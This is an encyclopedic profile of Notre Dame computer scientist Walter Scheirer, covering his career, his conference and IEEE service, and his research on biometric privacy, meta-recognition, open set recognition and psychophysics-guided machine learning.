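# Walter Scheirer: the career and research of a computer vision scientist

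## Education, posts, honors and present role

Walter J. Scheirer is a computer scientist at the University of Notre Dame in Indiana, where he is the Dennis O. Doughty Collegiate Professor of Engineering. He works mainly in computer vision, the branch of artificial intelligence that extracts information from images and video. According to the IEEE Computer Society's short official biography, *Walter Scheirer*, his research helped establish open set recognition, the study of programs that can detect when an input belongs to none of the categories they were trained on. (The Society is the computing branch of the IEEE, a worldwide association of engineers.) Scheirer also writes about the history and ethics of technology, and for about two decades he has helped run the conferences where computer vision researchers publish much of their work.

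### Recognition, classifiers and biometrics

Most of Scheirer's technical research concerns recognition, which means assigning an image, a sound or a text to a known category or identity. Examples include deciding whether a photograph shows a bicycle, which person a photograph shows, or which of several poets wrote an unsigned poem. Researchers have tended to treat these as separate problems. In *Walter Scheirer*, the profile on his University of Notre Dame department's website, he says he wants to break away from this "persistent compartmentalization" with methods that work on both vision and language.

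The program that makes the assignment is a classifier. It learns what a bicycle looks like from training data, a collection of examples that people have already labelled, rather than from written rules. In a typical design, each image is first converted into a list of numbers that describe it, called features. The learning procedure then looks for a boundary that separates the bicycles from the other training images, and a new image gets the label of whichever side it falls on. The choice of training data is very important because a classifier trained only on cats and dogs will label a horse as one or the other, unless its designer has given it a way to decline.

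Biometrics is the identification of people by bodily traits such as fingerprints, faces or irises. When a person enrolls in a biometric system, the system stores a template, a compact numerical record of the trait, and compares later measurements with it. A phone makes one comparison to check whether a face belongs to its owner, while a police search of a fingerprint database makes many. Two measurements of the same finger are never quite identical, so the system computes a similarity score and accepts a match if the score is above a threshold. The threshold must be high enough to keep strangers out but low enough to admit the right person. Stored templates also create a privacy problem, because people can't replace a leaked fingerprint as they can a leaked password.

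### From Lehigh to Harvard, 2004–2015

According to his department's profile, Scheirer earned a B.A. in computer science and international relations in 2004 and an M.S. in computer science in 2006, both from Lehigh University in Pennsylvania, and a Ph.D. in engineering from the University of Colorado in 2009. The University of Notre Dame's official faculty roster gives the same years but lists the Lehigh degrees as a Bachelor of Science in computer science and a Master of Engineering. The department's version is probably right, because it is more specific and a separate biography, *Walter Scheirer* on Notre Dame's technology ethics site, also lists a B.A. and an M.S.

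Scheirer earned his doctorate at the Colorado Springs campus. *Walter J. Scheirer*, his entry in Neurotree, an online database of academic lineages, lists Terrance Boult as his adviser and a dissertation on the privacy, security and performance of biometric systems. According to Boult's online CV, *Terrance E. Boult*, he joined the Lehigh faculty in September 1994, started a vision laboratory there, became the founding chairman of the computer science and engineering department in July 2001, and left for Colorado Springs in June 2003. His last years at Lehigh overlapped with Scheirer's time there as an undergraduate.

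Scheirer and Boult have continued to work together. Boult lists a joint patent on cryptography with biometric data, a series of papers with Scheirer on open set recognition from 2014 onward, and a volume they co-edited on theories of novelty. Boult also held several of the professional offices that Scheirer later took on, and Scheirer did some of his earliest conference work with him.

Scheirer was director of research and development at Securics, Inc. from 2007 to 2012, according to Red Hat Research's *Walter J. Scheirer*. The University of Notre Dame describes Securics as an early-stage company producing biometric technologies that enhance privacy. For about the first two years he was also writing his dissertation, which was on biometrics, and he stayed at the company for roughly three years after he finished.

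In 2012 he moved to Harvard University as a postdoctoral fellow, working with David Cox until 2015. He was affiliated with the School of Engineering and Applied Sciences, the Department of Molecular and Cellular Biology and the Center for Brain Science, an unusual range for someone with an engineering degree and a background in fingerprints and faces. During this time, his research turned toward human and animal vision.

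### Notre Dame since 2015

Scheirer joined Notre Dame's Department of Computer Science and Engineering in 2015. *Honors, promotions, and new faculty in CSE* (University of Notre Dame, 2020) announced his promotion to associate professor with tenure for the academic year beginning in August 2020. The announcement describes a research team that uses computational and neurobiological methods to study computer vision, sensory processing and language. Neurotree lists Joel Brogan, Nathaniel Blanchard, Sreya Banerjee and Rosaura VidalMata among his doctoral students; all four finished between 2019 and 2021.

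Scheirer was next promoted, to full professor, between March 2024 and June 2025. The University of Notre Dame's *Walter Scheirer*, a list of his press appearances, includes a *USA Today* article of 15 March 2024 that describes him as an associate professor. By 25 April the same newspaper was calling him "a professor of engineering", but this is weak evidence of a promotion because journalists use "professor" for all ranks. The university's official roster lists him as a full professor as of 30 June 2025. It also lists him as a fellow of the Joan B. Kroc Institute, Notre Dame's center for peace studies.

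His chair adds to the confusion about his rank, because he held it before he was a full professor. The university and its engineering college award collegiate professorships for excellence in research, teaching and service, and assistant and associate professors can hold them too, according to the University of Notre Dame's *Seven engineering faculty named collegiate professors*. Scheirer was first the Dennis O. Doughty Collegiate Associate Professor of Computer Science and Engineering, a title that still appears on some of the university's older pages, and is now the Dennis O. Doughty Collegiate Professor of Engineering. His colleague Taeho Jung took a similarly named chair on 1 July 2026, as the Dennis O. Doughty Collegiate Professor of Data Security and Privacy, according to the University of Notre Dame's *Seven engineering faculty named Collegiate Professors*.

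In 2020–21 Scheirer was a faculty fellow at the Notre Dame Institute for Advanced Study, where his project was titled "Those Who See, Think They Know Beyond Mistake: Visual Media and Trust". The subject belonged to the humanities, though he received tenure in engineering the same year. His book on internet fakes followed in 2023. The institute's biography, the University of Notre Dame's *Walter J. Scheirer*, lists him as the holder of four U.S. patents, an associate editor of *Pattern Recognition* and a member of the editorial board of *Scientific Reports* at the time. His funders included the National Science Foundation and the U.S. Agency for International Development, but most of those listed were military, police or intelligence bodies: the Army, the Office of Naval Research, the Department of Homeland Security, the FBI's Biometric Center of Excellence and IARPA, the research agency of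 the U.S. intelligence community. These agencies have uses for programs that recognize faces or detect altered pictures.

### Running the conferences

Computer vision researchers publish their most prominent results at conferences more than in journals, so conference organizers have much of the influence that journal editors have in other sciences. The main meetings are the Conference on Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition (CVPR), the International Conference on Computer Vision (ICCV) and the smaller Winter Conference on Applications of Computer Vision (WACV). Two organizations support all three: the Computer Society's Technical Community on Pattern Analysis and Machine Intelligence (TC PAMI), which any researcher may join for free, and the Computer Vision Foundation, a non-profit.

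Scheirer has held posts at these meetings since soon after his doctorate. A general chair is in charge of the whole conference, while program chairs organize the reviewing and choose the papers. The table is based on the IEEE Computer Society's *Conferences*, a record of chairs going back to the 1980s, and on CVPR's *2026 Organizing Committee*.

| Year | Conference | Scheirer's post |
|---|---|---|
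| 2012 | WACV, Breckenridge | General chair, with Boult |
| 2013 | WACV, Clearwater Beach | Program chair |
| 2014 | WACV, Steamboat Springs | Program chair |
| 2020 | WACV, Aspen | Program chair |
| 2022 | WACV, Waikoloa | General chair |
| 2024 | CVPR, Seattle | General chair |
| 2026 | CVPR, Denver | Finance chair |
| 2027 | ICCV, Hong Kong | General chair |

Scheirer shared every general and program chair post with colleagues, and in Seattle he was one of five general chairs. He is the only finance chair on the committee's list. A finance chair manages the budget, which directly concerns TC PAMI and the foundation as CVPR's financial sponsors.

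Scheirer chaired TC PAMI from 2021 to 2026, as Boult had from 2006 to 2009. The job is mostly coordination. The Computer Society and the Computer Vision Foundation jointly administer the steering committees that govern the three conferences. According to the foundation's *CVPR and ICCV Steering Committee Members*, the TC PAMI chair has a non-voting seat on the committee for those two conferences. The chair also prepares the community's annual meeting, which is held during CVPR and open to anyone interested in how the field is run. The chair can do much to shape the meeting, but those who attend make the decisions. According to PAMI-TC's *PAMI NewsLetter* (2024), members had until 20 May to send Scheirer motions for a meeting on 20 June, and he was to circulate the full set before the vote.

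### The Mark Everingham Prize

In 2022 TC PAMI awarded Scheirer its Mark Everingham Prize, which commemorates a computer vision researcher and goes each year to people whose unselfish work has benefited others in the field. The prize comes with $3,000 and a plaque. According to the IEEE Computer Society, nominations must address how many people the work has helped and how much, the time and effort it took, how far the candidate tried to meet needs others had overlooked, and how long the benefit is likely to last.

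Most of the winners built something that other researchers use. One of the first awards, in 2013, went to the makers of OpenCV, a free software library, and the 2016 winners include the team behind ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled images. Fewer have won for organizing, as Terrance and Ginger Boult did in 2014 for managing conferences and workshops. Scheirer is in this second group. His citation reads, "Outstanding long-term service to the computer vision community." The prize is evidence of how colleagues regard his work for the conferences, not of the merits of his research. He was chairing TC PAMI when he received it, although an awards committee chooses the winners.

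### Posts in late 2026

Scheirer no longer chairs TC PAMI. The IEEE Computer Society's *Technical Community on Pattern Analysis and Machine Intelligence* reports that members elected Gang Hua of Amazon as chair for the 2026–2027 term, and the society's *Executive Committee Officers* lists Scheirer as chair emeritus. Several biographies, including the society's own, still call him the chair. Hua and Scheirer are both general chairs of ICCV 2027, which opens in Hong Kong on 2 October.

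Scheirer is chief technical officer of the Computer Vision Foundation. Biographies usually describe him as a board member, though the foundation's *Boards* marks his office as the only non-voting one. Boult is the treasurer. The foundation's best-known service is an open-access archive of papers from its conferences since 2013. Under the policy in the foundation's *CVF Sponsored Conferences*, the archive keeps each paper as its authors submitted it for publication and treats that file as the final version. Authors who later find a mistake correct a separate preprint, and the archive links to it.

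His newest office is a seat on the Computer Society's Board of Governors, which guides the society on policy. Eleven candidates stood for six places in 2025. The IEEE Computer Society (2025) announced in September that Scheirer had won 2,158 votes, the fourth-highest total, with 4,457 ballots cast and a turnout of 13 percent. His term runs from 1 January 2026 to 31 December 2028. He is also a member-at-large of the executive committee that oversees the society's technical and conference activities.

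As a candidate for the IEEE Computer Society's Board of Governors, Scheirer published the required position statement in *Meet the Candidates for 2026-2028 Board of Governors*. He promised to help program chairs handle the "explosive increase" in papers at the largest conferences, support smaller meetings that were struggling to grow, and promote areas of computer science that he thought were underrated because of the field's "near singular focus on AI". He was most worried about reviewing, which he thought the growing number of papers and generative AI had changed for the worse. He argued that the society would have to rethink both how it reviews papers and what it expects of "genuine authorship".

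## Biometric security and open set recognition

Scheirer completed his dissertation, "Improving the Privacy, Security, and Performance of Biometric Systems", in 2009. His papers with Boult from that period cover the same subjects. Some are about protecting stored fingerprints from theft. Others are about predicting when a biometric system has picked the wrong person, and his work on open set recognition grew out of these.

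### Replacing a stolen fingerprint

Because people can't change their fingerprints, a template stolen from one system could help a thief get into any other system that uses the same finger.

Websites limit the damage from password theft by storing a hash of each password, a scrambled version that is impractical to reverse. The site hashes whatever the user types and checks that the two hashes match. *Private Eyes*, a paper on remote biometric authentication, points out that this is hard to do with fingerprints because templates vary from one scan to the next. Even a tiny difference produces a completely different hash. Encrypting the templates solves only part of the problem. In their joint patent *Bio-Cryptography* (US 8,838,990), Boult and Scheirer (2014) note that a conventional system must decrypt the template for every comparison, so whoever does the comparing has to be trustworthy.

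Other researchers had tried to bind a fingerprint to a cryptographic key, in designs such as the "fuzzy vault". Scheirer and Boult published attacks on these designs in 2007. An attacker with two vaults made from the same finger could combine them to recover both the print and the key. Anyone who had the key, including the system's owner, could recover most of the print.

Their alternative was the revocable biometric token, or biotoken. The basic patent is Boult's alone, but he and Scheirer developed the idea together. The system scales and shifts measurements by amounts that can differ for each user, then splits each result into a coarse part and a remainder. It encrypts or hashes the coarse part and leaves the remainder readable. For example, with no scaling or shift and steps of 10, a fingerprint measurement of 47.3 would have a coarse part of 4 and a remainder of 7.3. If a second scan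 gave 46.8, the coarse part would still be 4, and the remainder would be 6.8.

To compare two scans, the system checks whether the scrambled coarse parts are identical, without unscrambling them. If they match, it measures the distance between the remainders. Otherwise, it records a fixed penalty. A thief who sees the remainder 7.3 can't tell whether the original was 7.3, 47.3 or 97.3. After a theft, the operator can change the transformation and issue a new token for the same finger.

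The joint patent the two filed in 2008 adds a way to hide data inside a token, which they then called a bipartite biotoken. In one use, a login server puts a one-time password into a token made from the user's stored one and sends it to the user's computer. The user scans a finger, and a close enough match releases the password. An error-correcting code recovers the password even if some measurements disagree. Each transaction can have its own token, so a captured token is of little use later. Scheirer and Boult (2009) tested the method on a standard fingerprint collection, running 750 million comparisons with impostors. Tokens protect only the stored record and can't stop someone from copying a fingerprint left on a glass.

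### Meta-recognition

A fingerprint or face search ranks a gallery of known people by their similarity to the input. A fixed threshold is a crude test of the top result, because a score that is good for a blurred photograph may be poor for a sharp one. *Meta-Recognition* (Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues, 2010; journal version 2011) proposed judging the top score against the other scores from the same search. Anderson Rocha, of the University of Campinas in Brazil, became one of Scheirer's most regular collaborators. The other authors were Boult and Boult's former doctoral student Ross Micheals, then at the U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology.

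The method has four steps:

1. Sort the similarity scores and keep the highest few dozen or few hundred.
2. Set the top score aside, because it may be the true match.
3. Fit a Weibull distribution, a flexible curve with adjustable shape and scale, to the remaining scores, which are probably all non-matches.
4. Use the curve to calculate how likely a non-match would be to score as high as the top one. If this is very unlikely, the top score is an outlier, and the system predicts that the recognition succeeded. Otherwise it predicts a failure.

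The researchers often got good results with a cutoff so strict that a non-match would have about a 1 in 100 million chance of reaching it.

The choice of curve comes from extreme value theory, which shows that if the largest values in big samples settle into a stable pattern, it must belong to one of three families of distributions. Most similarity scores have a fixed limit, and for such values the family is a form of the Weibull. Scheirer and colleagues argued that the top of a ranking consists of maxima, because if one divides the gallery into many groups and takes the best score from each, the highest of these make up the top of the whole ranking. The method therefore doesn't require knowing how non-match scores are distributed overall. The argument does need a large gallery, and scores that are independent or at least don't depend on the order in which they arrive.

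In 1,204 searches with one face recognition program, the correct person came first 935 times. When the researchers tuned meta-recognition to miss successes and failures at the same rate, that rate was about 10 percent, compared with about 20 percent for a plain threshold on the top score. They also applied the method to fingerprints, objects and image searches. Its main weakness was that accuracy depended heavily on how many top scores were included, a number they had to choose by experiment. Scheirer returned to the subject in *Post-recognition Score Analysis* (2017), a chapter of his book on extreme value theory in visual recognition.

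### Defining the open set problem

A search may produce no outlier because the person isn't in the gallery. Meta-recognition can therefore reject strangers, but only by checking the output of a classifier that has already been trained. In *Toward Open Set Recognition* (2013), Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues addressed the problem during training. Face recognition researchers had run open set tests before, but Geng, Huang and Chen, in their survey *Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition* (2018), credit the 2013 paper with the first formal definition of the problem.

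The paper starts from a flaw in the support vector machine (SVM), then a very popular classifier. In its simplest form, an SVM separates two groups of training examples with a flat boundary, placed as far as possible from the nearest examples on each side. If one group is dogs and the other is frogs and birds, the SVM classifies everything on the dog side as a dog, however far it is from any dog in the training data, so it could easily misclassify a raccoon as a dog.

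Scheirer and colleagues call the region far from all training examples open space. They define open space risk as a fraction:

open space risk = volume of open space labelled as the class / total volume labelled as the class

If a classifier labels 100 units of volume as "dog" and 80 of them are far from any known dog, the risk is 0.8. For an ordinary SVM, whose "dog" side extends without limit, the risk approaches 1 as the region considered grows. Minimizing this risk alone would favor a classifier that rejects almost everything, so the researchers add the error on the training examples, multiplied by a constant that sets the balance between the two. They define open set recognition as finding the classifier with the smallest total.

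They also wanted to measure how open a given test is:

openness = 1 − √(2 × training classes / (target classes + testing classes))

Target classes are those the classifier has to identify. Suppose a classifier trains on 10 classes and has to identify all 10, but its test includes 30 classes, 20 of them new. Openness is then 1 − √(20/40), or about 0.29. If the test had only the original 10 classes, openness would be 0.

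Geng and colleagues show that the formula can give an impossible value. If a program trains on 10 classes, has to identify only 3 and is tested on 15, its openness is about −0.05, although a test with new classes can't be less open than a closed one. They replace the number of target classes with the number of training classes, which gives 0.11. The earlier example with 10 classes still gives 0.29, because its target and training classes are the same, but in other cases the value changes a lot. Scheirer and colleagues report an openness of 42 percent for an object recognition test with 30 training classes and 88 testing classes, which requires counting all 88 as targets. The revised formula gives 29 percent. Openness values from different papers are therefore comparable only if the classes were counted in the same way.

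### From the 1-vs-Set machine to the Extreme Value Machine

Scheirer and colleagues' first solution was the 1-vs-Set machine. It trains an ordinary SVM, then adds a second, parallel boundary on the far side of the known dogs, so that only inputs between the two boundaries count as dogs. It then moves both boundaries in or out to reduce the combined risk.

To test it, the researchers trained classifiers on images from one collection, Caltech 256, and took the unknown objects from another, ImageNet. In the main experiment, with 88 classes, they trained each classifier on 70 images of its own class and 14 from each of five others. They then tested it on 30 images of its class mixed with 435 images of the other 87. The researchers did not rely on accuracy, because a program that finds one of 100 positive images and correctly rejects 100,000 negative ones is 99.9 percent accurate but nearly useless.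 They used the F-measure instead, which combines the share of positive images found with the share of positive answers that are right.

The 1-vs-Set machine nearly always did significantly better than SVMs with the same kind of flat boundary. In the most open test, it made 8,129 fewer false identifications than the standard SVM. A separate experiment with faces showed why earlier tests had missed the problem. With 12 known people and no strangers, the two methods did about equally well, but a large gap appeared as the researchers added impostors, up to 82 in all. However, the space between the new method's two parallel boundaries is still unlimited in every other direction, and the researchers called the method only a first step.

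Scheirer, Jain and Boult brought extreme value theory into open set recognition in 2014 with the Weibull-calibrated SVM, or W-SVM. For each class, one SVM learns only from examples of that class, and another learns to separate it from the other classes. Weibull curves turn their scores into probabilities. The underlying model makes the probability of belonging to a class fall as an input gets farther from the known examples in any direction, which limits the risk of assigning unfamiliar inputs to that class. In the researchers' tests, the W-SVM was significantly better than existing methods at detecting objects and reading characters, but it required more computation and storage.

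*The Extreme Value Machine* (2015) dropped the SVMs. Ethan Rudd and Lalit Jain, doctoral students of Boult's, wrote it with Scheirer and Boult, and the final version appeared in a journal in 2018. The earlier methods used extreme value theory to adjust the scores of a finished classifier, while the Extreme Value Machine uses the theory to build the classifier itself.

For every training example, the program finds the nearest examples of other classes and halves the distances to them, since the halfway point is a natural place for a boundary. It fits a Weibull distribution to these half-distances. The probability that a new input at distance *d* belongs with the example is then

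exp(−(d/λ)^κ)

where λ and κ are the scale and shape of the fitted curve. The probability is 1 at the example itself, 0.37 at distance λ, and close to 0 far away. Examples in crowded regions get a small λ and isolated ones a large λ. A new input goes to the class with the highest probability, or to "unknown" if no probability reaches a threshold.

The program looks for a small set of examples to keep that covers the rest. An example is redundant if another of the same class gives it a probability of at least 0.5. The program can also add new classes without retraining on all the old data, which is useful because a system that rejects unknown inputs will often need to learn them once a person has labelled them.

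In one of their two main experiments, Rudd and colleagues used a collection of printed letters, choosing 15 letters at random for training and adding up to 11 more in testing, and repeated this 20 times. The Extreme Value Machine did almost as well as the W-SVM, but kept fewer than half of the training examples and was about a tenth of the size. The design gave both methods an advantage by setting the rejection threshold to half the openness of the test, which nobody would know in advance in real use.

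The other experiment used ImageNet. The program started with 50 classes and learned 50 more at a time until it had 200. At each stage, the researchers tested it with between 0 and 200 unknown classes. The program beat the leading method for this task, Bendale and Boult's nearest non-outlier algorithm, at every point. By the end it had kept 74,845 of 255,224 training examples, or 29 percent. The researchers estimated that a third method would need 18 years to finish training.

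The number of nearby examples used in each fit is hard to justify. Extreme value theory doesn't determine it, and the best number for ImageNet was 33,998, about half of the first batch. Rudd and colleagues admit that half the data wouldn't ordinarily be called extreme. They argue that images described by 4,096 numbers can be near a boundary in many more directions than letters described by 16, but this is an explanation after the fact. The method has still been useful elsewhere. Günther, Cruz and colleagues (2017), in *Toward Open-Set Face Recognition*, found that its probabilities worked better for rejecting strangers than a threshold on ordinary similarity scores, though Rudd and Boult also co-wrote that study.

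### OpenMax and the case for better ordinary classifiers

By this time most researchers had moved from SVMs to deep neural networks, which learn their own features from images. These networks usually end with a step called softmax, which converts the scores for the known classes into probabilities that add up to 1, leaving none for "unknown". Bendale and Boult, working without Scheirer, adapted meta-recognition to create the best-known open set alternative, OpenMax, which they introduced in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (2016).

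For each class, OpenMax averages the scores that a trained network gives to correctly classified examples to get a typical pattern. It then fits a Weibull distribution to the distances of the examples farthest from that pattern. When a new image is unusually far from the pattern of a class, OpenMax lowers the score for that class and adds the difference to an extra "unknown" class. For instance, if it cuts a score of 10 to 7, it adds 3 to "unknown". Bendale and Boult found that OpenMax rejected unfamiliar images better than a threshold on softmax probabilities.

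In 2022 Sagar Vaze and colleagues questioned whether such additions were necessary. Kareinen, Skyttä and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Set Plankton Recognition*, summarize their finding that networks that are better at telling known classes apart also tend to be better at rejecting unknown ones. Rejecting an image when its highest raw score is low can work as well as more elaborate methods, or better. Researchers might therefore do more for open set recognition by improving ordinary classifiers than by inventing special ones. This seriously challenges methods like OpenMax, but it is less of a challenge to the 2013 paper's definition of the problem, because the simple method also rejects inputs and researchers still have to test it on unknown classes.

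In *Learning and the Unknown* (2019), Boult, Scheirer and others had already questioned whether low scores are enough to identify unknown inputs. They wrote that "uncertain is not unknown", because a network can give a high score to something it has never seen. But they also concluded that existing open set methods, including their own, were not good enough for deep networks.

A more direct reply is COSTARR (2025), a method by Ryan Rabinowitz, Steve Cruz, Scheirer and Boult. The last layer of a network multiplies each feature by a weight, and small weights suppress features that don't help separate the known classes. Rabinowitz and colleagues argued that the suppressed features can still reveal that an input is unknown, so COSTARR compares features from before and after the multiplication. In their tests on several types of network, with ImageNet's 1,000 classes as the known ones, it outperformed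 earlier methods. COSTARR still relies on a network trained in the ordinary way, so Vaze and colleagues may be right that much of the success at recognizing unknown inputs comes from having a good classifier. The two groups disagree over whether the classifier's highest score captures all the information useful for that task.

### Theories of novelty

Besides new classes, a robot may have to deal with a heavier load, a slippery floor or a broken camera. Researchers in different fields had been using "novelty" for all of these without a common definition. In 2021 Boult, Scheirer and twelve colleagues published "Towards a Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty", which defines something as novel if it differs from past experience by more than a set threshold. Whoever applies the framework has to specify the threshold and how to measure the difference.

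The framework separates novelty in the world from novelty in what a system observes and in the system's internal state. If someone repaints a room, the color is new in the world, but a black-and-white camera may record nothing unusual. With this distinction, a designer can tell whether a failure came from the sensor or from the program that interprets its data.

Boult and Scheirer also edited a book on the framework, whose chapters appeared in 2023. According to Boult, its examples include image classification and CartPole, a standard simulation in which a program balances a pole on a moving cart. DARPA, the U.S. Defense Department's research agency, funded the work through SAIL-ON, a program to develop AI systems that can cope with unexpected changes.

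## Using human perception to improve machine vision

The classifiers described so far learn from labels alone. A label records that a photograph contains a face, but not how easily people can see it. At Harvard, Scheirer and David Cox worked with Samuel Anthony and Ken Nakayama of the psychology department on adding this information. They measured how accurately and quickly people recognized each training image, then used the measurements to penalize a classifier's mistakes more heavily on some images than on others.

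The measurements come from psychophysics, in which researchers vary a stimulus in a controlled way and record how perception changes. For example, an experimenter might hide more and more of a face and note when people stop seeing it.

### Perceptual annotation

In *Perceptual Annotation* (2014), Scheirer, Anthony and colleagues compared the idea to learning accents. A newcomer to the United States may soon recognize a Deep South accent but be unable to tell a Midwestern accent from an East Coast one. A sensible teacher would start with the easy distinctions, but machine learning usually presents all the training images without regard to difficulty, including some that people can't classify.

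The researchers chose face detection, the task of finding any faces in an image, because people were still much better at it than computers. They ran two tests on TestMyBrain, a website where volunteers take psychological tests and get their scores explained.

The first test, "Face in the Branches", briefly showed three images side by side, and participants had to pick the one with a partly hidden face. Against a background of simple visual noise, people were nearly perfect with only 40 percent of the face visible. Face detectors from Google and the company face.com found almost no faces at that level. The researchers then made the backgrounds more face-like, which made the task harder for people too. They collected 41,650 responses to these harder images from 410 people.

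The second test, "Fast Face Finder", used ordinary photographs of faces that Google's software had missed, mixed with pictures of other things. Each image appeared for 50 milliseconds, and participants pressed a key for "face" or "no face". The test collected 337,932 responses from 3,250 people in seven and a half weeks.

The responses entered the training through the loss function, the formula that sets the cost of each mistake. A standard support vector machine uses

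loss = max(0, 1 − z)

where z is positive if the classifier is right and grows with the image's distance from the boundary. An image that is safely on the correct side, with z of at least 1, costs nothing. Scheirer and colleagues added a human term for images that fall short of this:

loss = 1 − z + c, if z is less than 1

The value of c comes from people's accuracy or reaction time on that image, and is 0 for training images that nobody was tested on. Suppose z is 0.4 and 90 percent of people recognized the face. If c is based on accuracy, it is 0.9, and the loss rises from 0.6 to 1.5. Training therefore puts more emphasis on classifying this image correctly than on correctly classifying one that most people missed.

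The extra penalty appears suddenly when z drops below 1, and a loss function with such a jump can leave training stuck on a solution that isn't the best available. The researchers accepted this risk, and in their experiments training took no longer than usual and produced more accurate classifiers. The classifiers also relied on far fewer training examples, often about a tenth as many.

To measure the effect, the researchers used FDDB, a public collection of 2,845 photographs containing 5,171 faces. They divided it into ten parts, trained each classifier on 200 image patches from one part plus 100 images that people had been tested on, and tested it on the other nine. The human-weighted loss improved the classifiers' accuracy in every comparison, and weights based on people's accuracy worked about as well as weights based on their reaction times. But the choice of image features made a much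 bigger difference than the human data.

The researchers also built a complete face detector, in which an older program proposed possible faces and the new classifier filtered them. The detector outperformed every method with published results on FDDB. They presented the gains as curves, and the curve for the same kind of filter trained with the standard loss is lower, so the improvement didn't come only from adding a second stage. Cox, Scheirer and colleagues (2019) later patented the method.

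### Finding the point where recognition fails

Researchers can also use psychophysics to test a finished program. Benchmarks usually report a network's average accuracy on a large collection of photographs. Because the photographs differ in lighting, angle, size and much else at once, the average gives little idea of why the network fails on particular ones. In *PsyPhy* (2016), RichardWebster, Anthony and Scheirer introduced software that tests a network as a psychologist would test a person, by changing one property at a time. The journal version appeared in 2019.

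For each class of object, the software finds the image that the network recognizes most confidently, so that any change should make the image harder to recognize or have no effect. It then alters the image in small steps, for example by blurring it a little more each time, and plots the network's accuracy at each step. The curve shows where recognition starts to fail.

The researchers tested five well-known networks on millions of images. In one experiment, they showed each network an object and had it choose which of two other images matched, so guessing would be right half the time. When they shrank the object to 20 percent of its original size, its structure was still clearly visible, but all five networks' accuracy fell to about 60 percent or lower.

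The five networks had different designs but the same training data, and they failed in similar ways. RichardWebster and colleagues concluded that training data influenced the networks' behavior more than design did. This is plausible, but training one design on several sets of data would have been a more direct test.

The researchers also gave 24 people some of the same tasks. People usually did better than the networks, but did worse when the images had lower contrast or higher brightness. The matching tasks are the fairer comparison, because in the naming tasks people chose from three possible answers and the networks from 1,000. All five networks date from 2012 to 2014, so later ones may not share their weaknesses, though the same procedure can test them.

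### Reading medieval manuscripts

At Notre Dame, Scheirer applied perceptual annotation to the digital humanities, the use of computation to study texts, history and culture. Libraries have put images of thousands of medieval manuscripts online, but scholars can't search the words until someone has transcribed them. *Measuring Human Perception to Improve Handwritten Document Transcription* (Grieggs, Shen and colleagues, 2019) describes a pilot study in which a reader who didn't know Latin got 35 percent of the characters wrong on a ninth-century page. The usual solution, paying many untrained people online to label data, therefore wouldn't work, so the researchers decided to get more information from each of a few experts.

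Their Latin material was a ninth-century manuscript from the abbey of St. Gall in Switzerland. The readers were graduate students fluent in Latin and trained in paleography, the study of old handwriting. A program showed them one character at a time, cut from the page, and timed how long they took to choose the matching letter. The researchers averaged these times over each line of text. They also timed people typing out lines from two standard collections of modern handwriting, one English and one French.

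The training penalty for each line is

z = m − r

where r is the reading time for that line and m is the longest time for any line. If the slowest line took 30 seconds, a line that took 5 seconds has a penalty of 25, and one that took 28 seconds has a penalty of 2. The system multiplies this penalty by the share of characters the network got wrong and adds the result to the ordinary loss. Mistakes on lines that people read easily thus cost the most. Grieggs and colleagues reasoned that a tool for scholars should at least avoid mistakes on writing that is easy to read.

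They trained three networks with and without the reading times, several times each, from different random starting points. The table gives average error rates on Latin lines not used in training.

| Network | Wrong characters, without timings | Wrong characters, with timings | Wrong words, without timings | Wrong words, with timings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRNN, a standard design | 6.78% | 6.45% | 32.11% | 30.80% |
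| URNN, with added image segmentation | 8.98% | 8.59% | 41.18% | 40.07% |
| CTransformer, with a transformer | 9.81% | 8.96% | 49.59% | 47.17% |

The gains are small but consistent. Across all three languages, the version with timings made fewer character errors in 40 of 44 pairs of runs that began from the same starting point. The largest improvement was in French, where the standard network's character error rate fell from 7.47 to 6.33 percent. The other two networks improved much less on the same text.

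Most of the progress on Latin came from training a network on the manuscript, rather than from adding the timings. Tesseract, a free text recognition program, got about 50 percent of characters wrong on a separate set of lines, even with Latin training data. The standard network got 8.65 percent wrong on those lines without the timings and 8.37 percent with them.

Many transcription systems also use a language model, which corrects unlikely sequences of letters. The researchers left it out of the main experiments because medieval Latin has no complete dictionary. For English, they added a language model, larger images and extra training on artificial handwriting, which lowered the character error rate to 3.37 percent, compared with 3.03 percent for the best published result. They reported this test only for the network trained with timings, so it isn't clear how much the human data still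 helped after the other improvements.

The system also can't expand the abbreviations that medieval scribes used constantly, such as *dnt* for *dicunt* ("they say"). Scholars normally write these out in full.

### Reaction times and unfamiliar objects

Scheirer's group next used human reaction times for open set recognition. In *Measuring Human Perception to Improve Open Set Recognition*, Huang, Prijatelj and colleagues (2022) argued that a network that is better at recognizing familiar classes should also be better at detecting unfamiliar ones. They took 335 classes of objects from ImageNet, kept 42 as unknowns for testing, and collected reaction times for images from 40 of the other 293.

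Paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk website saw a row of five pictures of one kind of object above a second row of five pictures. Reading the second row from left to right, they had to find the first picture of the same kind of object or answer that there was none. The researchers collected 211,074 reaction times. They discarded answers that took 28 seconds or more and the work of people who failed more than two of five very easy control questions.

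One weakness of the task is that a picture at the right-hand end of the row takes longer to reach. Huang and colleagues placed the pictures at random and averaged the timings for each one. But they used about 121,000 timings for some 12,400 pictures, or roughly ten each, and five people answered each question. A typical average may therefore come from only about two positions in the row, and some of a picture's apparent difficulty could be due to its position.

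The network they trained has five exits, so it can classify an easy image early and process a harder one further, which gives it something like a reaction time. The new loss function encourages the network to follow the human pattern. The function improved accuracy by 9.81 percent on known test images and by 33.18 percent on unknown ones, and the network beat ten earlier open set methods on several measures. The researchers deliberately limited the number of training images, and extra information about each image is likely to help most when there are few.

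In *Informing Machine Perception With Psychophysics* (2024), Dulay, Poltoratski and colleagues tried the approach on handwritten characters from many alphabets, most of them unfamiliar to the participants. In each of four experiments, 1,000 people judged whether pairs of images showed the same character. The researchers used the results to train ResNet50, a widely used network published in 2015. Using reaction times improved the network's accuracy in all four experiments, by 1.1 percentage points in the simplest and by up to 8 points in the others. Using participants' accuracy rarely helped much, although it had worked as well as reaction time in the 2014 face study. The researchers caution that their result may not apply to every task.

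They also suggest that the reverse approach might work, with larger penalties for mistakes on images that people find hard. If it did, the benefit might come from weighting training images unequally and not from making the network more human-like. Shuffling the reaction times among the images could test this, because it would keep the same set of weights but break their connection with what people saw.

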